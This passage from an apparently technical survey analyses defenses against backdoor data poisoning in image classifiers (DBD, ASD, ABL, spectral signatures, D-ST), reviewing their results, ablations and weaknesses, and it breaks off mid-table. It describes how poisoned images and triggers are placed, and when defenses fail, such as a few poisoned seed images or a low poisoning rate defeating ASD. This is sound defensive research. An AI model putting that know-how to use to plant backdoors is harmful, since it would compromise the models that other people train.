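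Ordinary classification errors may explain most of DBD's remaining attack success rate. A clean model with 81% accuracy that spread its mistakes evenly over 29 wrong classes would put about 0.7% of images in the target class. DBD's ImageNet rates are below that, so they give no sign of a backdoor. On CIFAR-10 the same estimate is about 0.9%, and only the 1.7% under Blended is clearly higher. In a second set of results, which SCLBD published with the code, the rate under Blended is 0.3%, so the excess may just be variation between training runs. *Training with More Confidence* (2022), which introduces a rival defense, reports similar CIFAR-10 results for DBD.

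In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, DBD lowered accuracy by 2.5 points under BadNets and 3.1 points under WaNet, although they reported the loss under dirty-label attacks as less than 2%. On ImageNet, DBD was sometimes more accurate than the undefended model, by as much as 1.1 points, but the test set of 1,500 images is too small for that difference to mean much. Against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, DBD kept the attack success rate below 0.5% at every setting they tried, with accuracy between 89.7% and 91.9%.

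### Taking DBD apart

Huang and colleagues also ran incomplete versions of DBD on CIFAR-10, which let us test their explanation of why the full method works. The cells again give clean accuracy and attack success rate.

| Version | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBD with an extractor trained on the labels | 93.7 / 100 | 93.5 / 99.9 | 81.9 / 98.4 |
| Frozen self-supervised extractor, final layer trained with cross-entropy | 82.3 / 5.2 | 81.9 / 12.2 | 80.3 / 9.5 |
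| The same, with SCE | 82.3 / 5.1 | 82.3 / 6.2 | 81.2 / 7.1 |
| The same, with the final layer then tuned on the trusted pool | 78.9 / 4.0 | 78.8 / 3.7 | 78.5 / 5.9 |
| Full DBD | 92.4 / 1.0 | 92.2 / 1.7 | 91.2 / 0.4 |

In the first row, the extractor has learned from the false labels, and the rest of DBD gives no protection, even though it still discards half the labels and trains with MixMatch. The theory predicts this, since a model that has learned the trigger will sort poisoned images into the trusted pool.

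However, that version sorts the images less well than full DBD, and its third stage starts from a network that already contains the backdoor. Either difference could be enough to ruin the defense, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It also does not show whether a defender needs self-supervised learning or just some model that has not learned the trigger. Gao and colleagues later built ASD without the self-supervised stage.

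Freezing a self-supervised extractor removes most of the backdoor by itself. With SCE, the attack success rate falls from nearly 100% to between 5% and 7%. A clean model with 82% accuracy would put about 2% of images from other classes in the target class if it spread its mistakes evenly. But the target class is cats, and networks often mistake other animals for cats, so the true baseline may be higher. Without the same measurement for a frozen model trained on clean data, we can't tell how much of the 5% to 7% is due to the trigger.

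The choice of loss made no difference under BadNets, but SCE halved the attack success rate under Blended and reduced it somewhat under WaNet. This fits the idea that Blended's overlay and WaNet's warp leave more of a trace in the features than BadNets' small square does, and that cross-entropy trains the final layer to rely on that trace more than SCE does.

Tuning the final layer on the trusted pool alone lowered the attack success rate a little further, but accuracy fell by about three points. The layer was trained only on images that were already easy for it to classify. The full method raised accuracy by about ten points over the frozen version with SCE and brought the attack success rate below 2%.

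This last improvement may not come entirely from the unlabeled images, because the third stage also retrains the extractor, which would probably help even without them. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with training the whole network on the trusted pool alone. The ablation therefore shows that the third stage matters, but not how much of its benefit comes from keeping the suspicious images.

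### Filtering the training set and starting again

Deleting suspicious images and retraining is the simpler and older approach. Huang and colleagues compared DBD's second stage, used as a filter, with two methods of this kind. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed one of them. The defender trains a network on the poisoned data and collects its features for all images that share a label. If some of those images carry a trigger, their features should lie off to one side. The method finds the direction v along which the features vary most and gives each image i a score:

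score(i) = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

Here r_i is the image's list of features and r̄ is the average for the class. The defender deletes the 1.5 × ε highest-scoring images in each class, where ε is an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and trains a new network on the rest. The other method, activation clustering, splits the features of each class into two groups and deletes a group that looks poisoned.

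The table shows how many poisoned images each filter left in CIFAR-10 and the attack success rate after ordinary training on the filtered data.

| Filter | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, ε = 500 | 1,801 | 2,421 | 2,500 | 98–100% |
| Spectral signatures, ε = 1,000 | 1,186 | 2,067 | 2,400 | 99–100% |
| Activation clustering | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0%, 0% and 99% |
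| DBD's second stage | 8 | 6 | 38 | Not tested |

Spectral signatures could not have succeeded at these settings. With ε at 1,000, the filter deletes 1,500 images per class, but the target class contained 2,500 poisoned ones, so at least 1,000 had to remain however good the ranking was. The ranking was good under BadNets, where 88% of the images deleted from the target class were poisoned. Setting ε to 2,500 would have met Tran and colleagues' definition, but the filter would then have deleted 3,750 images from every class, or three-quarters of the dataset. DBD was less constrained because it set aside 25,000 images, compared with the 15,000 deleted at the larger spectral setting.

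The ranking itself failed against Blended and WaNet. Among the 375 highest-scoring target-class images, fewer than 1% were poisoned under Blended and none under WaNet, although a random choice would have caught about a third. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) had already found a cause of such failures: the direction of greatest variation may reflect ordinary differences among clean images and have little to do with the trigger.

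Activation clustering's perfect scores against BadNets and Blended are probably an accident. Under BadNets it deleted 7,500 images, exactly the number that would have the target label if all the poisoned images came from the other nine classes. The new model was nine points less accurate than the undefended one and never classified a triggered image as a cat, as would be expected if the training data no longer contained any cats. Under Blended the filter deleted 12,214 images and accuracy fell by 17 points, nearly the drop expected from losing two classes. The 5,000 in the WaNet column is twice the number of poisoned images in a 5% attack, so that test apparently used a higher poisoning rate.

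Deletion did work in some experiments. In Tran and colleagues' own tests, the attacker added only 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The filter left at most 57 of them, and retraining brought the attack success rate close to that of a clean network. Hayase and colleagues corrected for the natural variation among clean images before ranking them. When the attacker used a one-pixel trigger, their retrained models had no backdoor, regardless of the number of poisoned images.

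As with ABL, a filter can fail by missing only a few poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues found that with that one-pixel trigger and no defense, about 64 poisoned images had little effect, 125 gave an attack success rate of 63%, and 250 gave 89%. Other triggers need fewer. In *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) placed 1,000 BadNets images in CIFAR-10 and trained an extractor with SimCLR, as DBD does. They then deleted every image whose label disagreed with those of its nearest neighbors in feature space. This removed about 97% of the poisoned images and 11% of the clean ones. Only 32 poisoned images remained, but a new network trained on the filtered data still had an attack success rate of 68.9%.

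To fix this, the researchers relabeled a deleted image and returned it to the training set whenever its neighbors agreed strongly enough on another label. The attack success rate fell to 4.2%. Deleting a truck image that contains the trigger, instead of relabeling it "truck", deprives the model of a counterexample to the attacker's rule.

The best reason to keep the suspicious images, as DBD does, may be that they can help the model learn to ignore the trigger. If the model guesses "truck" for an unlabeled truck with the trigger, MixMatch reinforces that guess. This could offset the few poisoned images in the trusted pool, and might explain why the 38 WaNet images did no visible harm. Another possible explanation is that WaNet needs more images to work. Wang, Karami and colleagues used 5,000 and still got an attack success rate of only 67.6% without a defense. Ordinary training on DBD's 25,000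 trusted images would help show which explanation is right, but Huang and colleagues do not report it.

### Changing the settings

The main setting in DBD is the share of labels the defender keeps. Huang and colleagues used 50% throughout their main tests. When they kept only 30%, accuracy stayed fairly high, which agrees with Berthelot and colleagues' finding that MixMatch needs few labels. The attack success rate was close to zero at every share they tried, even though a larger trusted pool carries more risk.

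They also raised the poisoning rate as far as 20%, and DBD still prevented the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. At that rate the dataset contains 10,000 poisoned images, which fit in a suspicious pool of 25,000 as long as the sort still ranks them as suspicious. Wang, Karami and colleagues found a case where DBD failed as the number of poisoned images grew. The trigger in that case was a faint pattern added to the whole image.

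Replacing individual parts of DBD changed its results little. With MoCo-V2 or BYOL in place of SimCLR, the three dirty-label attacks succeeded 0.2% to 1.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues also replaced SCE with two other losses for noisy labels, generalized cross-entropy and active passive loss, and the attacks succeeded 0.8% to 1.5% of the time. Accuracy with both losses was 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than with SCE against all three attacks, so SCE may not be the best choice.

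DBD was equally insensitive to the form of the BadNets trigger. Huang and colleagues moved the square to five places and varied its size from one pixel to 4 by 4 pixels, and the attack success rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.4%. The rate was 0.4% against an attack that draws its trigger from a range of patterns.

### Missing attacks, datasets and rivals

Most of the evidence comes from three dirty-label attacks, two of which, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017. Huang and colleagues did not test the input-aware attack or the sample-specific attack, though both were already available. They tested one attack designed to defeat DBD, and it failed. None of their tables gives DBD's accuracy on a clean dataset, so they do not show how much accuracy a developer would lose by using the defense when there is no attack.

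Huang and colleagues did not compare their defense with ABL. It was the closest alternative, since it also trains on the poisoned data and needs no clean images.

The DBD researchers tuned the competing defenses themselves, and in one respect generously. They tried several settings of DPSGD and NAD in each case and aimed to report the one with the largest difference between clean accuracy and attack success rate. A real defender could not choose settings this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. DBD, by contrast, used the same share of labels in every case.

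The tuning was not always as favorable to NAD as they describe. For NAD against WaNet on CIFAR-10, they report 91.8% accuracy and a 9.5% attack success rate, but another setting they tried gave 88.1% and 3.6%, which is better by their own rule. On ImageNet, NAD's attack success rate against WaNet was still falling at the last setting they tried, so a longer search might have improved it. These slips are too small to reverse the ranking, since DBD's attack success rates in those two cases were 0.4% and 0.3%.

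Narrow tests of this kind are normal in the field. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that most used about three datasets and one to five attacks. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset. Only about a fifth of the papers used the full ImageNet-1K benchmark, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images.

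A defense's performance can depend heavily on the scale of the dataset. Abad and colleagues tested 16 defenses, and only one kept both high accuracy and a low attack success rate on ImageNet-1K. The 16 did not include DBD. DBD's sorting step works only if the self-supervised features separate the true classes, which is harder with 1,000 classes than with the 30 that Huang and colleagues used.

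## 2023: the adaptive splitting defense

Gao and colleagues presented ASD at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. They designed it to fix three weaknesses of DBD. Like DBD, ASD splits images into two pools by loss, discards the labels in the suspicious pool and trains on both pools with MixMatch. Its code also builds on DBD's.

DBD starts slowly because the defender has to finish the self-supervised stage before sorting any images. Gao and colleagues made this stage longer than necessary in their comparison by running SimCLR for 1,000 epochs instead of the 100 that Huang and colleagues used. DBD's second stage then trains the final layer on every label in the dataset, including the false ones. In the third stage, DBD keeps discarding the labels of hard clean images because their loss is about as high as that of poisoned images.

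ASD addresses the first two problems by starting from seed images that the defender knows to be clean (100 of them on CIFAR-10). These replace the self-supervised stage, and the model never trains on the whole set of given labels. To address the third problem, ASD switches late in training from sorting images by how high their loss is to sorting them by how quickly it falls.

### Three choices about two pools

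Gao and colleagues describe ABL, DBD and ASD as versions of one procedure. The defender splits the dataset into a trusted pool and a suspicious pool that do not overlap, then trains the model to minimize

total loss = sum of L_s over the trusted pool + λ × sum of L_u over the suspicious pool

L_s measures how badly the model's prediction fits the given label, while L_u depends on the image alone. Designers of such a defense must choose how to fill the pools at the start, how to update them during training, and what to do with the suspicious images.

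| Choice | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the pools | Train on all labels for 20 epochs, then isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss | Train an extractor without labels and a final layer on all labels, then suspect the half with the highest loss | Trust the seed images and suspect everything else |
| Updating them | Never | Every epoch, by loss | Every epoch, by loss and later by the fall in loss |
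| Using the suspicious images | Unlearn them | Learn from them without their labels | Learn from them without their labels |

ABL does not quite fit the formula because its unlearning step trains the model to stop predicting the suspicious images' labels, which L_u does not use. The framework works better for comparing DBD and ASD, which use their suspicious images in the same way and differ only in how they choose them.

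### From 100 labels to 25,000

ASD trains the network for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, in three stages.

| Stage | Epochs | Images in the trusted pool | How ASD chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–60 | 100, rising to about 1,300 | The seeds, plus the images with the lowest loss in each class |
| 2 | 61–90 | 25,000 | The half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss |
| 3 | 91–120 | 25,000 | The half whose loss falls least when a copy of the model trains on all labels |

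The network starts with random weights. At first, MixMatch treats only the 100 seeds, ten per class, as labeled and all other images as unlabeled. Every five epochs, the trusted pool grows by ten images per class, those with the lowest symmetric cross-entropy among the images with that label. By epoch 60, the pool holds about 130 images per class.

At every epoch of stage 1, ASD empties the pool, puts the seeds back and uses the current model to choose the other images again. An image that entered by mistake can therefore drop out once the model improves, but the seeds stay in even if one of them carries a trigger.

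To keep the model from learning the trigger, DBD trains it on all the images without their labels, while ASD trains it with labels but only on images without triggers. In both cases, the model represents a triggered truck labeled "cat" mostly as a truck, so the image has a high loss and stays out of the trusted pool.

Turner and colleagues' filter already worked like this, though it missed most of the poisoned images. ASD starts with 100 clean images instead of their 1,024, but its task is easier because it only needs to find a few images per class that are almost certainly clean, rather than find the poisoned ones. When the attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10 by labeling images from other classes "cat", 7,500 images have that label and a third of them are poisoned. Ten images chosen at random from these would include three or four poisoned ones on average. A model that can recognize the most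 obvious cats will pick far fewer, even if it still confuses many of the rest.

This stage needs few labels because MixMatch also learns from the unlabeled images. Berthelot and colleagues reached an error rate of 11% with 250 labels, and ASD's trusted pool exceeds 250 images after about 10 epochs. But ASD adds the images that are already easiest for its model, which learns less from them than it would from a random sample.

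Stage 1 must choose images class by class. When Gao and colleagues instead took the same number of images from the dataset as a whole, accuracy collapsed because the classes became unbalanced. A model that has seen ten examples of each class will be better at some classes than others. If it is better at ships, ship images will have the lowest losses and fill the new places in the pool. The model then gets even better at ships and has little chance to learn about cats.

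Stage 2 enlarges the trusted pool nearly twentyfold at once, and selecting images by class becomes dangerous at this stage. Suppose an attacker poisons 20% of a 50,000-image training set, using images from other classes relabeled "cat". The label "cat" then appears on 15,000 images, of which only 5,000 show cats. If ASD kept half the images with each label, it would keep 7,500 labeled "cat", and at least 2,500 of them would be poisoned, however good the ranking was. ASD instead ranks the whole dataset together, so it can fill all 25,000 places from the 40,000 clean images.

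This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that BadNets got past the defense at a 20% poisoning rate when stage 2 chose by class. With the normal stage 2, BadNets had an attack success rate of 0.9%. The danger is smaller at a 5% poisoning rate, where half of the 7,500 images labeled "cat" is 3,750, and there are enough real cats to fill those places.

### The meta-split

At the end of stage 2, the trusted pool is full of images the model already classifies well, so further training on them does not help much with hard clean images. Gao and colleagues defined these as the 5,000 clean images with the highest loss, and a rule that keeps the lowest-loss half of the data excludes them almost by definition.

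No cutoff on the loss of a single model can solve this problem. In a model that has not learned the trigger, hard clean images have losses as high as poisoned ones. In a model that has learned it, as Zhao and Wressnegger found, some clean images have losses as low as poisoned ones. ASD therefore compares two models, one from before it learns the trigger and one from after. Every epoch in stage 3 begins with the following procedure, which Gao and colleagues call the meta-split:

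1. Copy the current model.
2. Train the copy for one epoch on all 50,000 images with their given labels, using ordinary cross-entropy.
3. Compute the symmetric cross-entropy of every image under the original model and under the copy.
4. Subtract the second loss from the first to get the image's loss reduction.
5. Put the 25,000 images with the smallest loss reduction in the trusted pool and delete the copy.

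The original model then trains on the new pools with MixMatch. The copy trains on the poisoned labels and may well acquire the backdoor, but this does no harm because it is only used to sort images.

The next table shows the calculation for three images. It uses the same loss formula as before, with C = 9.21, where p is the probability that a model gives to the stated label. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the rule.

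| Image | p, original | p, copy | Loss, original | Loss, copy | Loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hard clean | 0.20 | 0.30 | 7.53 | 6.57 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned | 0.05 | 0.98 | 9.05 | 0.19 | 8.86 |

The hard clean image ranks close to the poisoned one when images are sorted by the original model's loss, but close to the easy one when they are sorted by loss reduction. The copy learns the trigger in a single epoch because the same pattern appears on 2,500 images with the same label. A bird photographed against a bright sky offers no such shortcut, so the copy's loss on that image hardly changes. Sometimes the copy's loss on a hard image rises, which makes the loss reduction negative and puts the image among the first to be added to the trusted pool.

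The meta-split uses the observation on which Li and colleagues built ABL, that networks learn poisoned images unusually fast. ABL measures this in the model it keeps, while ASD measures it in a disposable copy, after the original model has learned the ten classes. By then the loss on most clean images is already too low to fall much further, so the drop on poisoned images stands out.

The rule can also restore ordinary labeling mistakes. If an annotator labels a truck "cat" and the image carries no trigger, stage 2 would discard the label because of its high loss. But the copy cannot learn that label in one epoch, so stage 3 would tend to treat the image as a hard clean one and restore the label. CIFAR-10 contains few such mistakes, so the experiments would not reveal the problem, but images scraped from the web contain many more. The meta-split would also miss any attack whose trigger the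 copy learns slowly.

### How long, how fast and how many layers

The meta-split works only if the copy learns enough to pick up the trigger but not enough to fit the hard clean images. Gao and colleagues varied three settings to see how wide this range is.

Accuracy fell when the copy trained for several epochs instead of one, because the copy then learned the hard clean images too, so their losses dropped and ASD left them out. A learning rate that was too low also reduced accuracy. Gao and colleagues suspect that the copy then fails to learn even easy clean images, so their losses barely drop and they take places that could have gone to harder images.

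The number of layers the copy can change also affects security. If it can change too few, the trusted pool again fills with easy images and accuracy drops. When the copy could change all its layers and only 1% of the data was poisoned, the losses of clean and poisoned images fell by more similar amounts. More poisoned images then entered the trusted pool, and the model could learn the backdoor.

The paper is inconsistent about how the copy is trained. According to the appendix, the copy trains by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.015 and a batch size of 128, and updates the final layer and half of the layers in the feature extractor. The main text gives a different optimizer and a different choice of layers. The README in Gao and colleagues' code explains how to run the defense against BadNets but does not mention either setting. Anyone reimplementing ASD from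 the paper alone has to guess, and a wrong guess about the layers could weaken the defense at low poisoning rates.

The learning rate also changed between experiments, to 0.02 for the face dataset VGGFace2 and 0.01 for the MobileNet network. A defender can tune it partly by watching clean accuracy, but cannot see whether a change has let in more poisoned images.

The meta-split can be used without the rest of ASD. Gao and colleagues added it to DBD and tested the combination against BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack. The combined defense kept accuracy above 91% and the attack success rate below 4%, with far fewer training epochs.

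### Results on four datasets

The main experiments cover six attacks, five at the usual 5% poisoning rate and the label-consistent attack at 2.5%. Across the six, ASD averaged 93.3% accuracy and a 1.1% attack success rate on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the averages were 97.0% and 0.1%. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, they were 82.7% and 0.3%.

Gao and colleagues also tested ASD on the faces of 30 people from VGGFace2. The table compares ASD with ABL on this dataset and on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

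| Attack | ABL, CIFAR-10 | ASD, CIFAR-10 | ABL, VGGFace2 | ASD, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8 / 1.1 | 93.4 / 1.2 | 91.2 / 19.6 | 90.9 / 0.5 |
| Blended | 91.9 / 1.6 | 93.7 / 1.6 | 90.1 / 96.7 | 91.8 / 0.6 |
| WaNet | 84.1 / 2.2 | 93.1 / 1.7 | 92.6 / 74.6 | 91.2 / 0.8 |
| Input-aware | 93.4 / 5.1 | 93.2 / 1.3 | 91.3 / 59.7 | 92.1 / 0.4 |
| Refool | 82.7 / 1.3 | 93.5 / 0 | 91.1 / 51.1 | 90.4 / 0.5 |
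| Label-consistent | 86.6 / 1.3 | 93.1 / 0.9 | 91.3 / 0 | 91.8 / 0.2 |

ASD's average attack success rate of 1.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to the roughly 0.7% that ordinary mistakes would produce at 93.3% accuracy, so it is not evidence that a backdoor survived. Under BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, ASD was 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models. Its accuracy was 93.8% when trained on CIFAR-10 with no poisoned images. Huang and colleagues had not published a comparable figure for DBD.

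For each attack, Gao and colleagues tested ABL with six values of the threshold γ, from 0 to 0.5, and reported the best result. At γ = 0.5, the value that Li and colleagues recommend, five of the six attacks, all but the label-consistent one, succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10. ABL's best results against four of the six attacks came at γ = 0. Since cross-entropy is never negative, that setting amounts to ordinary training before the isolation step. ASD used one group of settings for all six attacks, so the comparison, if anything, favors ABL.

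Gao and colleagues reported an accuracy of only 50% to 56% for the repair method NAD on VGGFace2 under BadNets, Blended and WaNet, whereas Huang and colleagues had obtained 81% to 87% with the same dataset and attacks. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on VGGFace2 with a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate they used on CIFAR-10, which may have damaged the models. They also found that DBD failed against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10.

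In a further CIFAR-10 test against the sample-specific attack, ASD had an accuracy of 92.4% and an attack success rate of 2.1%. Another CIFAR-10 test used an "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one, instead of assigning every image to the same target class. This attack succeeded 3.6% of the time against ASD and 89.6% without a defense.

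### More poison, less poison and missing stages

ASD's results hardly changed as the poisoning rate rose. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent. Accuracy stayed between 92.3% and 94.2%.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Blended | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| WaNet | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

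For Blended and WaNet, the attack succeeded most often when the attacker poisoned the fewest images. The meta-split may explain this. With 500 poisoned images instead of 2,500, the copy has fewer chances to learn the trigger during its single epoch, so the loss on those images falls less and more of them can be mistaken for hard clean images. The attack success rates are still low, but an attacker would gain nothing against ASD by poisoning more data.

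Changing the target label, or the size and position of the BadNets square, left the attack success rate at 2.2% or less. Other networks were slightly more vulnerable. In a test of four networks and four attacks, the highest success rates were for BadNets on MobileNet (4.6%) and VGG-11 (3.7%). When Gao and colleagues varied the share of images that ASD treats as clean in stages 2 and 3 from 30% to 70%, accuracy stayed above 90% and the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

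Without stage 3, accuracy was only about 80%, some 13 points below the full method. Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement in stage 3 to the hard clean images, but that cannot be the only reason ASD needs this stage, because DBD also discards the labels of hard images and still reaches about 92%. DBD, however, starts from an extractor that has already learned useful features from all 50,000 images, and it trains with MixMatch for 190 epochs. ASD starts from 100 labels, so the images with the lowest loss at the end of stage 2 may cover a much narrower range of cats and trucks. Hard images probably help a model more when its training has been this limited.

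Gao and colleagues also measured how many poisoned images entered the trusted pool. They report a "split rate" of at most 1.2% for WaNet and 1.1% for the input-aware attack, but it is not clear what this is a percentage of. A rate of 1.2% would mean 30 images if it is the share of the 2,500 poisoned images that entered the pool, or as many as 300 if it is the share of the pool that was poisoned. The figure for ABL under WaNet, 33.2%, fits neither definition. ABL isolates only 500 images, so at least 80% of the poisoned images must stay in the larger group, where they make up at most about 5% of the total.

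Even 30 poisoned images would be a surprisingly large number for a defense to tolerate. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) describes an extension of ABL that also separates out a clean subset, between 50% and 90% of CIFAR-10. Fewer than five poisoned images in that subset were enough to raise the attack success rate noticeably. ASD may be less sensitive because, as with DBD, correct guesses for the triggered images in the suspicious pool could offset the few false labels.

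### How much depends on the seeds

Unlike ABL and DBD, ASD uses images known to be clean, which gives it an advantage in these comparisons. Gao and colleagues also tested ASD with fewer of these images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Attack | 10 seeds | 50 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.6 / 0 | 91.4 / 4.8 | 93.4 / 1.2 |
| Blended | 92.5 / 99.1 | 86.8 / 10.4 | 93.7 / 1.6 |
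| WaNet | 85.9 / 99.7 | 92.7 / 6.2 | 93.1 / 1.7 |
| Label-consistent | 93.0 / 3.6 | 93.0 / 2.4 | 93.1 / 0.9 |

With one seed per class, the Blended and WaNet attacks succeeded almost every time. A model trained on a single labeled cat cannot reliably tell cats from trucks, so ASD's first selections from the images labeled "cat" are little better than random, and about a third of those images carry the trigger. Once a few of them are in the trusted pool, the model begins to associate the trigger with "cat". Other triggered images then have a low loss, so ASD adds them to the pool too when it re-sorts the data at every epoch, a step meant to correct its early mistakes.

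The BadNets result with ten seeds is probably not a success, even though the attack success rate was exactly zero. That rate, with an accuracy of 80.6%, is what one would expect from a model that has largely stopped predicting "cat", the target label. The defender would notice the poor accuracy. Under Blended, a completely backdoored model had an accuracy of 92.5%, which would not worry the defender.

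With 100 seeds, the defender's choice of images made little difference. Gao and colleagues drew five different sets at random, and the average attack success rate was between 1.5% and 2.2% for each of four attacks. The results in the main table are slightly better than average. For BadNets, the attack success rate there is 1.2% and accuracy is 93.4%, compared with averages of 1.9% and 92.5% over the five draws.

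The seeds must also be clean. When four of the 100 were poisoned, the Blended attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. All poisoned images have the target label, so the four poisoned seeds fall in a single class. If the defender still has ten seeds per class, four of the ten seeds labeled "cat", the target class, carry the trigger. They stay in the trusted pool for all 60 epochs of stage 1 because ASD cannot remove them during that stage.

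Other defenses are just as sensitive. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added poisoned images to the clean sets that five existing methods rely on. One method, which detects poisoned images by their unusual frequency patterns, caught 99.95% of BadNets images when it had 100 clean images, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. I-BAU, a backdoor removal method, reduced the attack success rate on traffic signs to 12.6% with a clean set of 1,000 images, but the rate was 81.8% when eight of those images were poisoned.

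### Finding 100 clean images

Whether ASD is practical depends on where the seeds come from. A company that buys most of its data can easily supply them if it took some photographs itself. Finding clean seeds is much harder if every image comes from the same untrusted source.

Picking seeds at random from the poisoned dataset would be risky, because at a 5% poisoning rate, ten random images labeled "cat" include three or four poisoned ones on average. The defender would have to inspect them first, and a person should be able to spot a truck labeled "cat". Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 professional data labelers, who each inspected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The labelers missed an average of 10.8% of the poisoned images across ten attacks that changed both image and label. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

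These error rates allow a rough estimate for ASD. If a labeler approves 91% of the real cats and 10.8% of the poisoned images, about 5.6% of the approved "cats" are poisoned. Ten of them would include at least one poisoned image about 44% of the time, but four or more, the number with which Blended succeeded, well under 1% of the time. Someone who needs only ten cats can also be pickier than a labeler judging 1,000 images, and skip any picture that looks odd or blurred. Careful inspection should therefore be enough against most dirty-label attacks.

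Manual inspection does little to stop clean-label attacks. The labelers in Zeng and colleagues' study missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct, which is hardly better than guessing. If a quarter of the target class is poisoned, as in the label-consistent attack, two or three of ten seeds that passed inspection would carry the trigger.

Software could choose the clean seed images for ASD. Zeng and colleagues found that several existing automatic methods were less reliable than random selection at choosing clean images, so they built META-SIFT. It looks for the split of the dataset at which a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other, since a model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. In their tests, it selected sets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks. If a defender used such a set as seeds, ASD's safety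 would depend on META-SIFT having chosen correctly.

Gao and colleagues also propose a transfer version of ASD that takes its seeds from a different dataset. They found that seeds from ImageNet worked for defending a model trained on CIFAR-10. An attacker who has poisoned one dataset usually has no access to the other, so the defender does not need to inspect the suspect images. This was a favorable test, though, because both datasets contain photographs of everyday animals and vehicles. A hospital training a model on its own type of scan, or a company training one to recognize its employees, may not find a public dataset that is similar enough.

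ASD needs only 100 clean images, fewer than earlier repair methods used. In the same experiments, NAD received 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) tested NAD and several other repair methods with just one clean image per class, the number at which ASD fails.

The number of vetted seed images needed grows with the number of classes. At ten seeds per class, a defender would need 10,000 for the full ImageNet benchmark, and would have to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog to vet them. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, argue that a training-time defense should not need clean reference data, because someone has to check it by hand. This objection is weak for a ten-class problem, where the check takes a few minutes, but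 much stronger for datasets with thousands of classes, which developers are also least able to collect themselves.

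## 2022 to 2026: other ways to find and use the suspicious images

Most competing defenses that followed DBD work without vetted seed images. They also look for other signs of poisoning, such as how rotating an image changes its features, or how confidently a backdoored model classifies it.

After finding the suspicious images, DBD and ASD keep them as unlabeled data, while other defenses relabel them, unlearn them or throw them away. Throwing them away makes training simpler and faster, but it works only if the sorting misses very few poisoned images.

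### 2022: D-ST and the effect of rotation

Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, introduced D-ST ("distinguishment and secure training") at the conference NeurIPS in 2022. The defender first trains a model normally for a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor. The trigger then dominates the features of poisoned images, which form a cluster of their own. If the defender rotates the images, the cluster breaks up. A triggered truck's features move close to those of other trucks, while a clean truck's features move much less. The defender measures this movement with a score:

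score(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, and τ rotates the image and applies an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch or slant it. The score is the sum of the squared changes in all the features.

The defender treats the 20% of images with the lowest scores as clean, the 5% with the highest scores as poisoned, and the remaining 75% as uncertain. On CIFAR-10, these groups contain 10,000, 2,500 and 37,500 images. Chen and colleagues poison 10% of the training set, so even a perfect score would leave half of the 5,000 poisoned images outside the "poisoned" group. D-ST can tolerate this as long as those images are treated as uncertain, not clean.

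D-ST then trains a new feature extractor with what Chen and colleagues call semi-supervised contrastive learning. For the 40,000 poisoned and uncertain images, it uses SimCLR's loss, which ignores the labels. For the 10,000 clean images, it also pulls together the features of different images with the same label. Unlike MixMatch, this procedure does not predict labels, so it cannot assign the false label to a triggered truck again.

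Finally, the defender trains the last layer to minimize

average of −log p over the clean group + λ × average of log p over the poisoned group

where p is the probability of the given label. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second makes the model unlearn the labels of the poisoned group, as ABL does. Its weight λ is only 0.001, because larger weights reduced accuracy. The uncertain images play no part in this stage.

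Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, D-ST averaged 91.7% accuracy and a 1.2% attack success rate. The label-consistent attack had the highest success rate, at 6.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy averaged 67.8% and the attack success rate was below 0.2% for all four attacks.

Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of training the extractor, keeping the loss for the last layer the same. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

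| Labels used to train the extractor | BadNets | Blended | BadNets, all-to-all | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 / 1.5 | 83.5 / 0 | 83.0 / 1.7 | 83.8 / 4.9 |
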